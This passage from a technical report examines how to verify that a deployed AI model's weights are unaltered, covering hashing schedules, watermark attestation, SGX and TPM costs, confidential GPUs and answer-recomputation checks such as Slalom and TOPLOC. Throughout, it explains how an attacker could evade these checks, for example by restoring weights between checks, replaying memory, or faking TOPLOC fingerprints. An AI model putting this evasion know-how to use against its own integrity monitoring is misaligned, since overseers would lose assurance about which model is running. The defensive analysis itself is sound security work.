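Sampling would therefore expose a replaced model in the first cycle but take much longer to find a few flipped bits. The *PrisonBreak* attacks would alter at most 25 blocks. Smaller blocks would not help against a single flip, because the chance of finding it in each cycle equals the share of the model that the cycle reads, here 1 gigabyte out of 100.

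A fixed rotation reads the same amount but goes through the blocks in order. It covers the whole model every 100 cycles, so it always finds a change that lasts that long. Over the same period, random sampling has a 37% chance of missing a single altered block. But an attacker who knows the rotation order can alter a block just after its check and restore it before the next check, about 99 cycles later.

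A checker can get most of both advantages by shuffling the blocks into a new secret order for each pass. A lasting change then goes undetected for at most 199 cycles, when its block comes first in one pass and last in the next. The attacker must not be able to see which blocks the checker has read, because those are safe to alter until the next pass begins. Another option is to spend half of each cycle on a rotation and half on random blocks. This finds any lasting change within 200 cycles, and any block could be checked in any cycle.

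### An attacker who restores the weights

None of these schedules works well against an attacker who alters a block for one answer and then restores the original bytes. If the answer takes one second and the checks happen at a known time each minute, the attacker can alter the block between checks and never be caught. A check at a random moment in each minute has about a 1 in 60 chance of falling in that second and a 1 in 100 chance of including the altered block, so it has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of catching the change. Hashing the whole model before and after every answer would also miss a change made and reversed between the two hashes.

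An attacker who controls the operating system can also see the checking program start and restore the original weights before it checks them. Restoring them with Rowhammer is harder. Each of the eight bit flips in the *GPUHammer* tests went in only one direction, so attacking the same cell again would not change it back.

Watching for writes is a better defence against brief changes made by software. The operating system or hypervisor can make the pages that hold the weights read-only and raise an alarm when a program tries to modify them, even if the attacker planned to reverse the change a moment later. But Rowhammer changes a page without writing to it, so it doesn't trigger the alarm. A provider worried about both kinds of attack needs write protection as well as repeated hashing.

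Even together, these measures do not cover some of the data that shapes an answer. Language model servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed in a KV cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines bit flips in this data, which several requests can share. The cache depends on what users type, so developers cannot publish a reference digest for it.

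### DeepAttest and AttestLLM

Two research systems combine page monitoring with timed checks. They are meant for device makers who want only authorized models to run on their hardware, and they check the model for a secret mark instead of comparing digests.

In 2019, Chen, Fu and colleagues built *DeepAttest* for image classifiers. The device maker fine-tunes the model so that selected layers, with about a tenth of its weights, carry a fingerprint unique to the device. It averages groups of these weights into a list w and trains the model until

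Xw ≈ f

where X is a secret grid of numbers and f is the fingerprint. An SGX enclave on the device copies in the marked weights, recovers a 31-bit code from them and stops the program if any bit is wrong. It runs this check when the model starts, when the operating system reports a modified page and whenever a trusted timer fires.

When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the marked weights, even small amounts produced wrong bits. On a processor with SGX, checking once per 100 images made classification 7.2% slower on average, while running the whole network inside the enclave made it about 12 times slower.

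With the settings used, an attacker who alters more than 4% of the model's memory blocks has at most a 10% chance of passing a check. For the largest model tested, 4% is about 11 megabytes, so this guarantee gives little assurance that a check would catch a single flipped bit.

The timer was also meant to protect the check when the operating system is corrupt. It can ensure that the check takes place, but a corrupt operating system could still give the enclave a clean copy of the weights instead of the ones the model is using.

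*AttestLLM* applies a similar idea to language models with 1 to 15 billion parameters on Arm processors. Each layer has its own watermark, averaging 20 bits. The protected code gives a layer a stored input and decodes the watermark from the layer's output, so it can check any layer without running the others. By default, it checks two to six layers after every 100 tokens (units of text) the model generates.

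The paper uses the same sampling mathematics, with layers in place of blocks. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers, and each round checks 4 of them. A 1,000-token conversation would trigger ten rounds. An attacker who alters 4 layers has a 61% chance of escaping one round but only a 0.7% chance of escaping all ten. An attacker who alters just one layer would escape all ten about 31% of the time, even if the watermark test detected every altered layer it checked.

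To test detection, the researchers fine-tuned four layers of Llama 3 8B on a dataset of toxic conversations, and the check detected the change in all four. The checks made generation 8% to 9% slower on average, while running the whole model in protected memory made it 473% to 626% slower.

*AttestLLM* also defends against the clean-copy trick, which an enclave alone cannot do. A hypervisor, which the device verifies at boot, tracks the running model's memory pages and confirms that they are the ones under test. However, the paper assumes that the operating system is trusted, so its results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who controls it.

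### Why a watermark is weaker evidence than a digest

Unlike a digest, which depends on every bit of the weights, a watermark depends only on certain patterns in them. In *DeepAttest*, about nine-tenths of the weights carry no fingerprint. Even in the marked layers, the fingerprint depends on averages over groups of weights, so an attacker could raise one weight and lower another in the same group by the same amount without changing the fingerprint.

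*AttestLLM* checks a layer's output, so that trick does not work on it, but its watermarks can also survive large changes. After the researchers fine-tuned every layer, 85% of the watermark bits were still correct. The layers failed the check only because the system requires all of a layer's watermark bits to match. Flipping a single bit in a weight might leave all of them correct, and the tests altered whole layers, not single bits.

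Reading a watermark also requires secret keys, whereas anyone with the weights can compute their digest. An outside auditor therefore has to trust the key holder or receive the keys. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, a 2023 summary of their work, that a side-channel attack on the TEE could leak the fingerprint and help an attacker forge it.

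Checking a model's behaviour on a test input has a similar weakness. Karamat and colleagues describe LM-Fix, which runs a fixed input through a language model and compares the last layer's result with a stored one. They point out that it misses bit flips with little effect and that the fixed input may not exercise every weight. An attacker who knows the input could look for changes that affect the model's output on other prompts but not on that one.

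### What to do after a mismatch

A mismatch may come from an attack, worn-out hardware, cosmic radiation, or a legitimate update for which the checker has not yet received the new reference. The operator can stop the model, reload the weights or raise an alert.

Stopping prevents further wrong answers and causes little disruption if another server can take over. *AttestLLM* also resets the device. But automatic stopping lets an attacker who can flip bits shut down the service. Uncorrectable ECC errors already have this effect on the cards in the *GPUThor* tests, because each error forces a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that repeated attacks could keep a cloud machine with an A6000 out of use for about 5.5 hours a day.

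Reloading the model removes the altered bits, which generally do not survive a restart anyway, according to Yao and colleagues. But fully reloading a large model can be slow. Karamat and colleagues note that storage and network speed often limit reload speed, and that saved copies can also be corrupt. Their method compares the model's internal results with those of a clean copy to find the damaged layers, then uses hashes to narrow the search.

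A checker with a digest for each block can identify which block changed. In the 100-gigabyte example, it could replace only 10 megabytes and hash the replacement before using it. The operator should save the altered block before replacing it, because reloading destroys evidence of how it changed. If the same block fails again, the operator should move the model to other hardware, since a weak memory cell can flip repeatedly and an attacker can reuse the same bug.

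An alert keeps the service running while somebody investigates. That may be reasonable for a rise in memory errors that ECC has already corrected. Lin and colleagues suggest monitoring these errors as a sign of Rowhammer, but they warn that the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. If a medical model's weights show a mismatch, an alert alone would let the altered model keep advising doctors.

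The operator also has to deal with answers the model has already given. With a fixed rotation at one cycle a minute, an altered block could have affected up to 100 minutes of answers. Random sampling has no such limit, so the checker should record when each block last passed. The protected code should also stop signing answers until a full check succeeds, so that a customer who never receives the alert will still reject the unsigned answers.

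## What do these checks cost in time and memory?

For a large model, the slowest check is usually hashing the weights, which takes one processor core between half a minute and several minutes per 100 gigabytes. A TPM quote adds about half a second, whatever the size of the model. The overhead of SGX depends mainly on whether the weights fit in the enclave page cache (EPC). Large models did not fit before 2021, when Intel introduced server chips with an EPC up to 2,000 times larger. To make that possible, Intel dropped a protection against physical tampering with memory.

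### Hashing the weights

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. A single core therefore has to hash the whole file in order, so the time grows in proportion to the file's size.

Hashing speeds differ between machines. PAL\*M took 29 seconds for a 15-gigabyte Llama model, mostly for hashing, or roughly 0.5 gigabytes per second. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, estimates that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. That is 18 to 36 seconds per model, or 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second.

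| Speed | Basis | 1 GB | 100 GB | 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GB/s | PAL\*M test | 2 s | 3.3 min | 33 min |
| 1.4 GB/s | Intel Labs estimate, slow end | 0.7 s | 72 s | 12 min |
| 2.8 GB/s | Intel Labs estimate, fast end | 0.4 s | 36 s | 6 min |
| 32 GB/s | Limit for copying data to a GPU | 0.03 s | 3 s | 31 s |
| 3,000 GB/s | Limit for reading a GPU's own memory | 0.0003 s | 0.03 s | 0.3 s |

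At the estimated CPU speeds, one core would need 10 to 19 minutes to hash DeepSeek's 1.6-terabyte V4 Pro. This delay matters to a provider that starts extra servers when demand rises, because each new server has to finish hashing before it can prove which model it runs.

Several cores can share the hashing if the reference value consists of separate digests, one for each file or block. Sixteen cores could then hash 100 gigabytes in about 5 seconds instead of 72, as long as the disk can supply the data that fast. The developer has to publish the reference in the same form, because the root of a Merkle tree differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the same file.

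Sampling during operation takes much less processor time. A checker that reads 1 gigabyte of a 100-gigabyte model every minute would use one core for less than a second each time, or about 1% of that core's time.

### The Intel Labs proposal to hash on a GPU

The Intel Labs researchers propose hashing the weights on the GPU that will run the model. A GPU has thousands of processing units, which can hash many blocks of weights at once and combine the digests into a Merkle tree. Hashing the copy in the GPU's memory would also remove the interval between checking a file on the CPU and sending it to the GPU.

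The paper's case for speed is weaker than it looks. The paper states that hashing 100 gigabytes on a CPU can take several minutes, but its estimate for 10,000 models implies 36 to 72 seconds. Either could be right for some machine, since hashing that much data at the PAL\*M speed would take more than three minutes. But the paper reports no measurement for either, and the longer time makes a GPU look more useful.

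It reports no measured GPU speeds either. The section headed "Performance Results" is empty, and a later section on "empirical" results describes trends without giving any times. The conclusion still states that GPU hashing cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

The paper also claims a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. Copying a gigabyte to the GPU at the paper's assumed 32 gigabytes per second would take 31 milliseconds. Even a full-width PCIe 5.0 connection, about twice as fast, would take about 16 milliseconds. The claim could be true only for weights already in GPU memory, and only if the GPU hashed them at more than a third of its memory read speed.

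A more basic problem is that the sample code hashes the model file and marks it as verified without comparing the digest with a reference value, although users can add a signature check. It then opens the file again to load the model into ordinary memory, so someone who controls the disk could swap the file between the two reads, which is the kind of attack the design should prevent.

The paper lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities that depend on TDX Connect, Intel's extension for bringing devices such as GPUs into a confidential VM. Without them, a remote verifier has no evidence that the GPU computed the digest correctly. The proposal is plausible because hashing separate blocks suits a GPU, but its speed claims are not a reliable basis for planning a service.

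### The TPM's own operations

The main processor hashes the weights and sends the TPM only the digest, because the TPM is a small chip on a slow connection. A TPM can hash data itself, but it typically accepts about a kilobyte per command. If each command took 20 milliseconds, hashing 100 gigabytes this way would take about three weeks.

Extending a register with a finished digest takes the same time for any model. *simTPM* (2019), a paper on building a TPM into a phone's SIM card, measured this at 21 milliseconds on an Infineon TPM in a laptop. That is negligible for one digest, but sending the TPM a separate digest for each of 10,000 blocks would take three and a half minutes, so a server should first combine the digests into a Merkle root.

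Linux's file measurements also add up. According to *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023), IMA takes about 11 milliseconds to load a small file and extend the register. The paper reports about 2,000 measurements on a Fedora 36 system with a policy that covers files owned by the administrator, for a total of about 22 seconds. IMA spends most of this time at startup, since it measures a file again only if the file has changed.

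A quote takes longer than an extend because the TPM has to produce a signature. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for 500 quotes on each of several systems. A hardware TPM took about 0.55 seconds per quote and a virtual TPM about 0.3 seconds. The hardware TPM therefore took less than twice as long, although the paper calls it "an order-of-magnitude slower". These times include running the command-line tools, so the chip itself accounts for only part of the 0.55 seconds.

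For comparison, producing TDX evidence took 0.05 seconds on Google's cloud and 1.1 seconds on a server Rezabek and colleagues set up themselves. They suspect that caching or other configuration differences explain the gap. Replaying the TPM's event log and comparing it with the registers took another 0.2 seconds.

A TPM takes half a second to produce a quote, and about two quotes per second is too few for a busy server to attach one to every answer. The server can instead certify a signing key with one quote, or cover many answers with one Merkle root. WAWEL, the system in the 2023 paper on virtualized environments, replaces the TPM with a faster cryptographic card that many virtual machines share. One card produced 7,500 quotes per second.

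### Entering an enclave and running out of memory

SGX adds a short delay whenever a program enters or leaves an enclave. Sunny and colleagues put it at 20,000 to 40,000 processor cycles, or 6 to 11 microseconds at 3.6 gigahertz. This would be negligible for a server that enters the enclave once per answer. Entering once for each of a model's 36 layers would add at most 0.4 milliseconds per token.

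Running out of EPC adds far more time, because reloading each page that the operating system has moved out takes about 40,000 cycles. Most language models read nearly all their weights to produce each token. An 8-gigabyte model fills about two million pages, so with an EPC of 128 megabytes it would spend about 22 seconds per token on paging alone.

Sunny and colleagues measured the slowdowns from paging and memory protection separately by simulating a processor with a 128-megabyte EPC. They ran standard benchmark programs, not AI models. Paging alone cut performance by 82%, so programs took between five and six times as long. The EPC had to evict a page only once every 5,000 instructions on average, but each fault took about 40,000 cycles. The tree that protected the memory from tampering cut performance by 17% on its own.

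### Measured inference inside SGX

Results on a real chip also point to paging. In *InferONNX*, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis ran image classifiers inside an enclave on an Intel Core i7-7700, a desktop processor with about 100 megabytes of usable EPC. Their runtime software took up 59 megabytes, leaving about 41 for the model.

The largest classifier, EfficientNet V2, takes up 451 megabytes on disk. Once loaded into memory, it ran 3.65 times slower inside the enclave than outside. The other large models ran 2.15 to 2.38 times slower. The processor completed a similar number of instructions per cycle for all the models, so the researchers blamed paging rather than slow computation.

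These figures leave out loading time. If the server fetched and decrypted a large model from disk for every request, inference took another 3.84 to 6.2 times as long. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis reduced this delay by splitting models into pieces that fit in the EPC and running them one after another. EfficientNet V2 needed 77 pieces and ran about four times faster than when the server loaded it whole.

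Loading the weights for each request improves security because the files use authenticated encryption, so the enclave rechecks the weights every time it decrypts them. A bit that flips in memory affects only the current request, since the next one starts with a fresh copy. Reloading the weights for every request would be too slow for a language model of many gigabytes.

A newer server chip should avoid most of the slowdown, because EfficientNet V2 needed about 530 megabytes while running and even the smallest EPC that Intel lists for recent Xeon generations holds 64 gigabytes. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis did not test a newer chip. They point out that newer SGX gives only partial protection against physical attacks, and leave open whether better performance would justify accepting that limitation.

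A large EPC removes the paging but does not make a CPU as fast as a GPU, so most providers would still want to run large language models on GPUs, whose memory is outside the EPC.

### How the integrity tree worked, and why Intel removed it

The first version of SGX encrypted enclave memory with the Memory Encryption Engine. For each small block of memory, the engine kept a counter that went up with every write and a MAC that depended on the data and the counter. Someone with access to the memory chips could not change the data without invalidating the MAC.

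An attacker could still try a replay, which means recording a block with its MAC and counter and putting all three back later. The old values would match one another. To detect this, the engine arranged the counters in a tree, where the MAC for each group of counters depended on a counter one level up. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor, where the attacker could not reach it. After a replay, the old counters would no longer match the level above.

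As protected memory grew, the tree needed either more time or more space on the chip. According to Johnson and colleagues, adding a level would protect eight times as much memory, but the processor would have to fetch data from more levels to check an access. The alternative was to keep more counters on the chip, where space is scarce. Sunny and colleagues calculate that 512 gigabytes of protected memory would need more than 8 gigabytes of counters. In their simulations, a tree of that size reduced an academic design's performance by 34%, twice the reduction in the original SGX.

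Intel therefore limited the EPC to at most 256 megabytes until its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors arrived in 2021. Those chips use AES-XTS, an encryption method that needs neither counters nor a tree. Johnson and colleagues describe the remaining overhead as a small delay on each memory access.

The EPC can now hold up to 512 gigabytes per processor, but some chips have a lower limit. Intel lists some fourth-generation chips with 128 gigabytes and some fifth-generation chips with 128 or 64. Two processors with 512 gigabytes each give a server a terabyte, which is enough for many open models but not for V4 Pro at one byte per parameter.

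### What the larger EPC gave up

Johnson and colleagues, who work at Intel, compare the two designs directly:

| Protection | Attacker | SGX with the tree | SGX without the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Software | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity | Software | Yes | Yes |
| Against replay | Software | Yes | Yes |
| Confidentiality | Hardware | Yes | Yes, with limits |
| Integrity | Hardware | Yes | No |
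| Against replay | Hardware | Yes | No |

Confidentiality is limited because AES-XTS always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Seeing the ciphertext once doesn't reveal the data, but an observer who watches it change can learn when a value repeats.

Yet Intel's support page on EPC sizes, last reviewed in June 2026, describes the EPC as "integrity-protected". Both descriptions are correct if "integrity-protected" refers only to software attacks. The processor still blocks unauthorized writes from the operating system, and firmware checks at startup that no two addresses within the EPC map to the same memory location. But the support page does not specify which attacks the protection covers, so a customer could easily conclude that the EPC also detects tampering with the memory chips.

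In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) calls the standard arrangement Logical Integrity Mode and says it protects integrity against software attacks but not physical ones.

Without this protection, an attacker can change encrypted weights but can't choose their new values. AES-XTS encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight 16-bit weights. If an attacker changes any bit of an encrypted block, all eight weights decrypt to unpredictable values. About half of all 16-bit patterns represent either a number of magnitude 2 or more or no valid number, so at least one of the eight will almost certainly be far outside the normal range. Blind tampering is therefore likely to ruin the model's answers, and it is poorly suited to the precise changes that *PrisonBreak* requires.

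Replay gives a physical attacker more control. Putting back an old copy of the same weights changes nothing, but a different model may have used the same memory since the last restart. A dishonest provider could load a cheaper model, record the encrypted memory, load the approved model in the same place, and restore the recording after attestation. This would take special equipment and careful control of memory addresses, but the processor would have no counter to detect it.

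### An optional check on each cache line

Some Intel server chips can restore part of the lost protection with Cryptographic Integrity Mode, in which the processor stores a 28-bit MAC with each cache line, the 64-byte unit in which it reads and writes memory. (The same paper also gives the length as 29 bits.) The MAC depends on the encrypted data, its address and a secret key, so the processor can detect data that someone has altered or moved. If it does, it returns a fixed pattern instead of the data and signals an error. A random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the 28-bit check.

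The MACs would normally take up about 5% of memory. Intel avoids this by storing them in the extra memory that servers have for error correction, which also means the check needs no additional memory accesses. But this leaves less room for error-correcting codes, so the server is less able to repair ordinary memory faults.

This mode improves protection against Rowhammer, because a bit flip that error correction fails to repair would invalidate the MAC. Intel rates its integrity protection against physical attacks as only partial. It does not stop replay, because the design has no counters and an old cache line still matches its old MAC. A verifier concerned about memory faults should ask for this mode, but one who distrusts the people with access to the server needs other safeguards.

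### Deadlines and worst-case delay

Average overhead can be misleading for a robot or a drone. A real-time system must produce each result before a deadline, and in a hard real-time system a late result counts as a failure even if it is correct. Engineers therefore plan around the longest time a task can take.

Babar and Hasan (2024) studied this problem in *DeepTrustRT* on a Raspberry Pi with Arm TrustZone, a TEE common in small devices. The protected memory was too small for a whole neural network, so the device loaded one layer at a time. Opening and closing a protected session took about 20 milliseconds per layer.

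In one example, three neural networks run at regular intervals on one processor. The calculations alone take 69% of the processor's time. Adding 20 time units of switching for each layer raises the total to 105%, so the processor must miss some deadlines. Grouping layers so that each network enters protected memory only twice lowers the total to 79%.

Tasks can miss their deadlines even when the total load is below 100%. Code inside the protected area runs without interruption, so an urgent task may have to wait for a less urgent one to leave. Babar and Hasan added two object-detection networks to a drone autopilot, for a total load of 75%. Two tasks missed their deadlines when the networks ran layer by layer, but none did when the researchers grouped the layers.

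These figures may overstate the delay for a well-designed system. Opening the session took 18 of the 20 milliseconds, while a call within an open session took about 0.3 milliseconds, so a program that could keep one session open would avoid most of the delay.

A weight check can make a system miss deadlines even if it uses little processor time on average. Suppose a robot has to react every 50 milliseconds, and a checker on the same core hashes 1 gigabyte of weights once a minute at 1.4 gigabytes per second. The checker uses only about 1% of the core's time, but if nothing can interrupt it, it blocks the core for 0.7 seconds and the robot misses about 14 deadlines in a row. Hashing the weights in 10-megabyte blocks, with other work in between, limits each pause to about 7 milliseconds.

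The robot's control program also shouldn't wait for a TPM quote. The average wait is half a second, but Rezabek and colleagues found that hardware TPMs were less consistent than virtual ones and sometimes took much longer than usual. A background task can request the quote while the control program keeps running.

The operating system decides when an enclave runs, so SGX cannot guarantee that a deadline will be met if the operating system is hostile. A system that must respond on time needs a safe fallback for when the enclave or a weight check is late.

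## What happens when the model runs on a GPU?

Large language models usually run on GPUs, which hold the weights in their own memory. Neither a TPM nor an SGX enclave can read that memory, so a digest computed on the main processor may not match the weights the GPU uses. The operating system controls the driver that copies the weights to the GPU, so an attacker who controls the operating system can let an enclave hash the approved model and then send the GPU one that costs less to run. An attack like *GPUHammer* can also change the weights after they reach the GPU.

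A verifier can deal with this by having an enclave check the GPU's results, by extending hardware protection to the GPU, or by testing the model's answers without relying on protected hardware in the server.

### Checking the GPU's arithmetic

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes much less time than computing it. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) therefore runs the multiplications on an untrusted GPU, while an SGX enclave checks the results and carries out the remaining steps. In VGG16, an image classifier, those remaining steps made up about 1.5% of the computation.

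The enclave uses a test that Freivalds published in 1977. To check that C = AB, it picks a random vector s and tests whether

Cs = A(Bs)

For n × n matrices, this takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. When n is 1,000, that is 3 million instead of 1 billion.

Suppose a layer receives two inputs, the rows of X, and has weights W. With semicolons between rows,

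X = [1 2; 3 4], W = [2 0; 1 3], XW = [4 6; 10 12]

The enclave picks s = (1, 2). It computes Ws = (2, 7) and then X(Ws) = (16, 34). Multiplying the GPU's answer by s also gives (16, 34), so the enclave accepts the answer. If someone has changed the weight 3 to 5 in the GPU's memory, the GPU returns [4 10; 10 20]. Multiplying that by s gives (24, 50), which doesn't match (16, 34), so the enclave rejects it.

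The wrong answer differs from the right one only in its second column, so it would pass only if the second number in s were zero. If the enclave picked each number from 0 to 9, that would happen 1 time in 10. In general, the chance that a wrong product passes is at most one divided by the number of values the enclave can choose from. Slalom chooses from about a million values and tests each layer twice, so a wrong layer has about a 1 in a trillion chance of passing. For a network with 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong result is less than 1 in 22 billion.

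The weights don't change between answers, so the enclave can compute Ws in advance and store only the result. For VGG16, this reduces the memory it needs from 550 megabytes to 36. The enclave must compute Ws from weights whose digest it has checked, and it must keep s secret. If the GPU's operator learned that s = (1, 2), the GPU could return (6, 5) in place of the first row, (4, 6), because both give 16 when multiplied by s. A side channel that leaked s would defeat the integrity check, just as a leaked attestation key would.

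The enclave repeats the test for every answer, so it checks the weights as they are used. The cause of a change doesn't matter, because a malicious driver and a flipped bit both produce wrong products. A changed weight can go undetected if the input it multiplies is zero, but then the change doesn't affect that answer.

Slalom processed 20.3 times as many images per second with VGG16 as the enclave did alone, and 3.6 to 6.4 times as many with MobileNet, a small network that does little arithmetic per layer. VGG16 was too large for the desktop processor's enclave memory, so part of its gain came from avoiding paging, and the gain would probably be smaller on a newer server chip. A GPU with no checks was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so Slalom reached at most about 40% of the GPU's normal speed.

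Freivalds' test also needs exact arithmetic. GPUs normally use floating-point numbers and round at each step, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. A correctly computed result could therefore fail the test. Slalom avoids this by multiplying every number by 256, rounding it to an integer and working modulo a prime just below 2²⁴. The classifiers' accuracy fell by less than 0.5%.

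Tramèr and Boneh tested only image classifiers. Language models are harder because their attention step, which relates the words of a text to one another, multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text, so the enclave cannot prepare for those products in advance. The enclave would also have to receive every layer's results and carry out the steps between layers for each token the model generates.

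### Spot checks during inference and training

*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) checks the GPU with inputs for which the enclave already has the correct outputs. Many layers are linear, so if inputs X₁ and X₂ give outputs y₁ and y₂, then 2X₁ + 3X₂ must give 2y₁ + 3y₂. The enclave can therefore combine a few stored examples into any number of new tests that look like users' inputs. Ten tests detected tampering with 99.9% probability, and SOTER took up to 72.6% less time per answer than running the whole model in an enclave. But the tests do not check the users' own answers, so a GPU that corrupted only one of those answers could go undetected.

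Training is harder to check because the weights change at every step, so the enclave cannot reuse a stored Ws. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) has the enclave recompute randomly chosen steps. An attacker might still plant a backdoor in a single unchecked step, so the enclave also limits how far each step can move the weights, which forces the attacker to corrupt many steps. If the attack requires corrupting 1% of 100,000 steps, recomputing about 690 of the 100,000 gives a 99.9% chance of catching at least one corrupted step. GOAT was 2 to 20 times faster than training entirely in an enclave.

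### Confidential GPUs

NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that works with a confidential VM on the main processor. In this mode, the GPU stops the host's software from reading or writing a protected region of GPU memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that access controls protect this region and that the GPU does not encrypt it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes weights in GPU memory as encrypted. Yin and Wang's account is probably more reliable because it draws on a separate analysis of the architecture. If they are right, the protection works against software but not against someone who can tap or disturb the memory chips.

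The GPU signs its own attestation report, which a verifier checks along with the VM's TDX quote. The report shows that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but it does not identify the model. Software in the VM therefore has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU, as PAL\*M does. The digest is still computed at load time, so it does not reflect later changes to the weights.

The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory directly, so the VM encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. The encryption adds an authentication tag, so the GPU can detect any change to the weights in transit.

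Published measurements of the overhead vary widely:

| Source | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | H100 | 17.7% and 21.1% on two language models |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13% to 27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1% to 3% when well configured, 30% to 40% with standard software |

These figures are compatible, because the overhead depends mainly on how often the software communicates with the GPU. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on the GPU ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, while the speed of copying data to it fell from 55 gigabytes per second to 11. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulated language model that sent 181 commands for each step, confidential mode made the step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long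 when they recorded the commands and submitted them together.

Loading the weights also takes longer unless the loading software works well with the encrypted link. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in 287 seconds with the standard loader and in 8.4 seconds with their own.

When a model is too large for one GPU, the traffic between GPUs also needs protection. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, can encrypt this traffic, but on the B300 the host still runs the software that configures the switch connecting the GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that attestation does not cover this software or the routes it sets, so a customer who rents several GPUs has to trust the host for both.

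### Attaching the GPU directly

Bounce buffers are necessary because, as Intel explains, the first generation of confidential VMs leaves devices outside the protected boundary. A newer industry standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), lets a VM admit a device after checking it. TDX Connect is Intel's implementation for the processor side. ksayid, in *Intel TDX Trusted I/O (TDISP)*, a set of technical notes, describes the main steps:

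1. Trusted software on the host collects the device's certificates and firmware measurements and opens a secure session with it.
2. The processor's TDX module sets up encryption on the link without revealing the keys to the hypervisor.
3. The VM checks the device's identity against its own policy and accepts it.
4. The device can then read and write the VM's memory directly.

This removes the extra copying, and the VM itself decides whether to admit the GPU, but its software still has to measure the weights.

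Google Cloud made confidential VMs with H100 GPUs generally available, as announced in *From clicks to clusters*, but direct attachment is at an earlier stage. NVIDIA's DGX Rubin NVL8, a 2026 system with Intel processors, still uses an encrypted bounce buffer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8*. Intel says only that NVIDIA plans to support direct attachment.

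On November 18, 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* reported what it called the industry's first demonstration of TDISP with Azure Boost, the company's networking and storage hardware. The demonstration reached up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, close to the speed Yin and Wang measured for a GPU without confidential mode. This suggests that direct attachment can remove most of the transfer overhead, although the demonstration did not use a GPU.

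### Accelerators without a confidential mode

Many AI accelerators have no such protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to connect one to a TEE on the main processor. The hardware or hypervisor can allow only the TEE to access the accelerator, or the operator can treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. The paper warns that this approach is "not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. It focuses on keeping weights secret, but the same weakness affects integrity, because someone with access to the connection could change the weights after the TEE has hashed them.

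Encrypting the weights does not necessarily prevent this. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a design for small devices in which the main processor and the AI accelerator share memory. On one such device, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, Naskar used ordinary administrator rights to read every weight of three models from memory. Tessera would keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt each 64-byte piece on its way into the accelerator. Naskar projects that this would preserve 98.4% of the memory's bandwidth, but the chip does not exist yet.

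Tessera uses AES-CTR, an encryption mode that combines each bit of data with one bit of a secret stream. Flipping a bit of the encrypted data therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. An attacker who can write to memory and knows the file's layout could flip the top exponent bit of a chosen weight without knowing the key. The AES-XTS encryption in newer SGX processors does not allow such precise changes.

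Naskar calls the missing integrity check "a security-critical gap" and proposes adding a MAC for each piece of data and a Merkle tree whose root stays in a protected part of the chip. Naskar has not designed these additions in detail, so the projected bandwidth does not account for their overhead.

### Rerunning the model to check an answer

A verifier who has the weights can check an answer without trusting the server's hardware. One way is to run the model again and compare its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Storing all of them would take too much space, and comparing ordinary digests would reject answers from honest servers, because rounding makes the activations differ slightly from one GPU to another.

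*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by keeping only the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, which rounding affects least. The provider records these values once every 32 tokens and encodes them in 258 bytes. The verifier then runs the model on the prompt and answer together, which is much faster than generating the answer one token at a time because the model can process all the tokens at once. The answer passes if the verifier's values are close enough to the provider's.

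TOPLOC's test allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponents. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, including a short one to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. TOPLOC also distinguished all four language models tested. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it added 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider, and checking took 81 milliseconds.

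Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, although using 8-bit numbers is an obvious way for a provider to save money. They also expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect. They did not test bit flips, but a flip that barely changes the largest activations would probably go undetected.

A provider can also have a small model write the answer and then run the large, approved model over the finished text to produce the right fingerprint. TOPLOC cannot detect this because it shows only that the approved model processed the text, not that the approved model chose the words. The provider still has to run the approved model once over each answer, so this saves less money than replacing that model completely.

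### Sampling a proof of the computation

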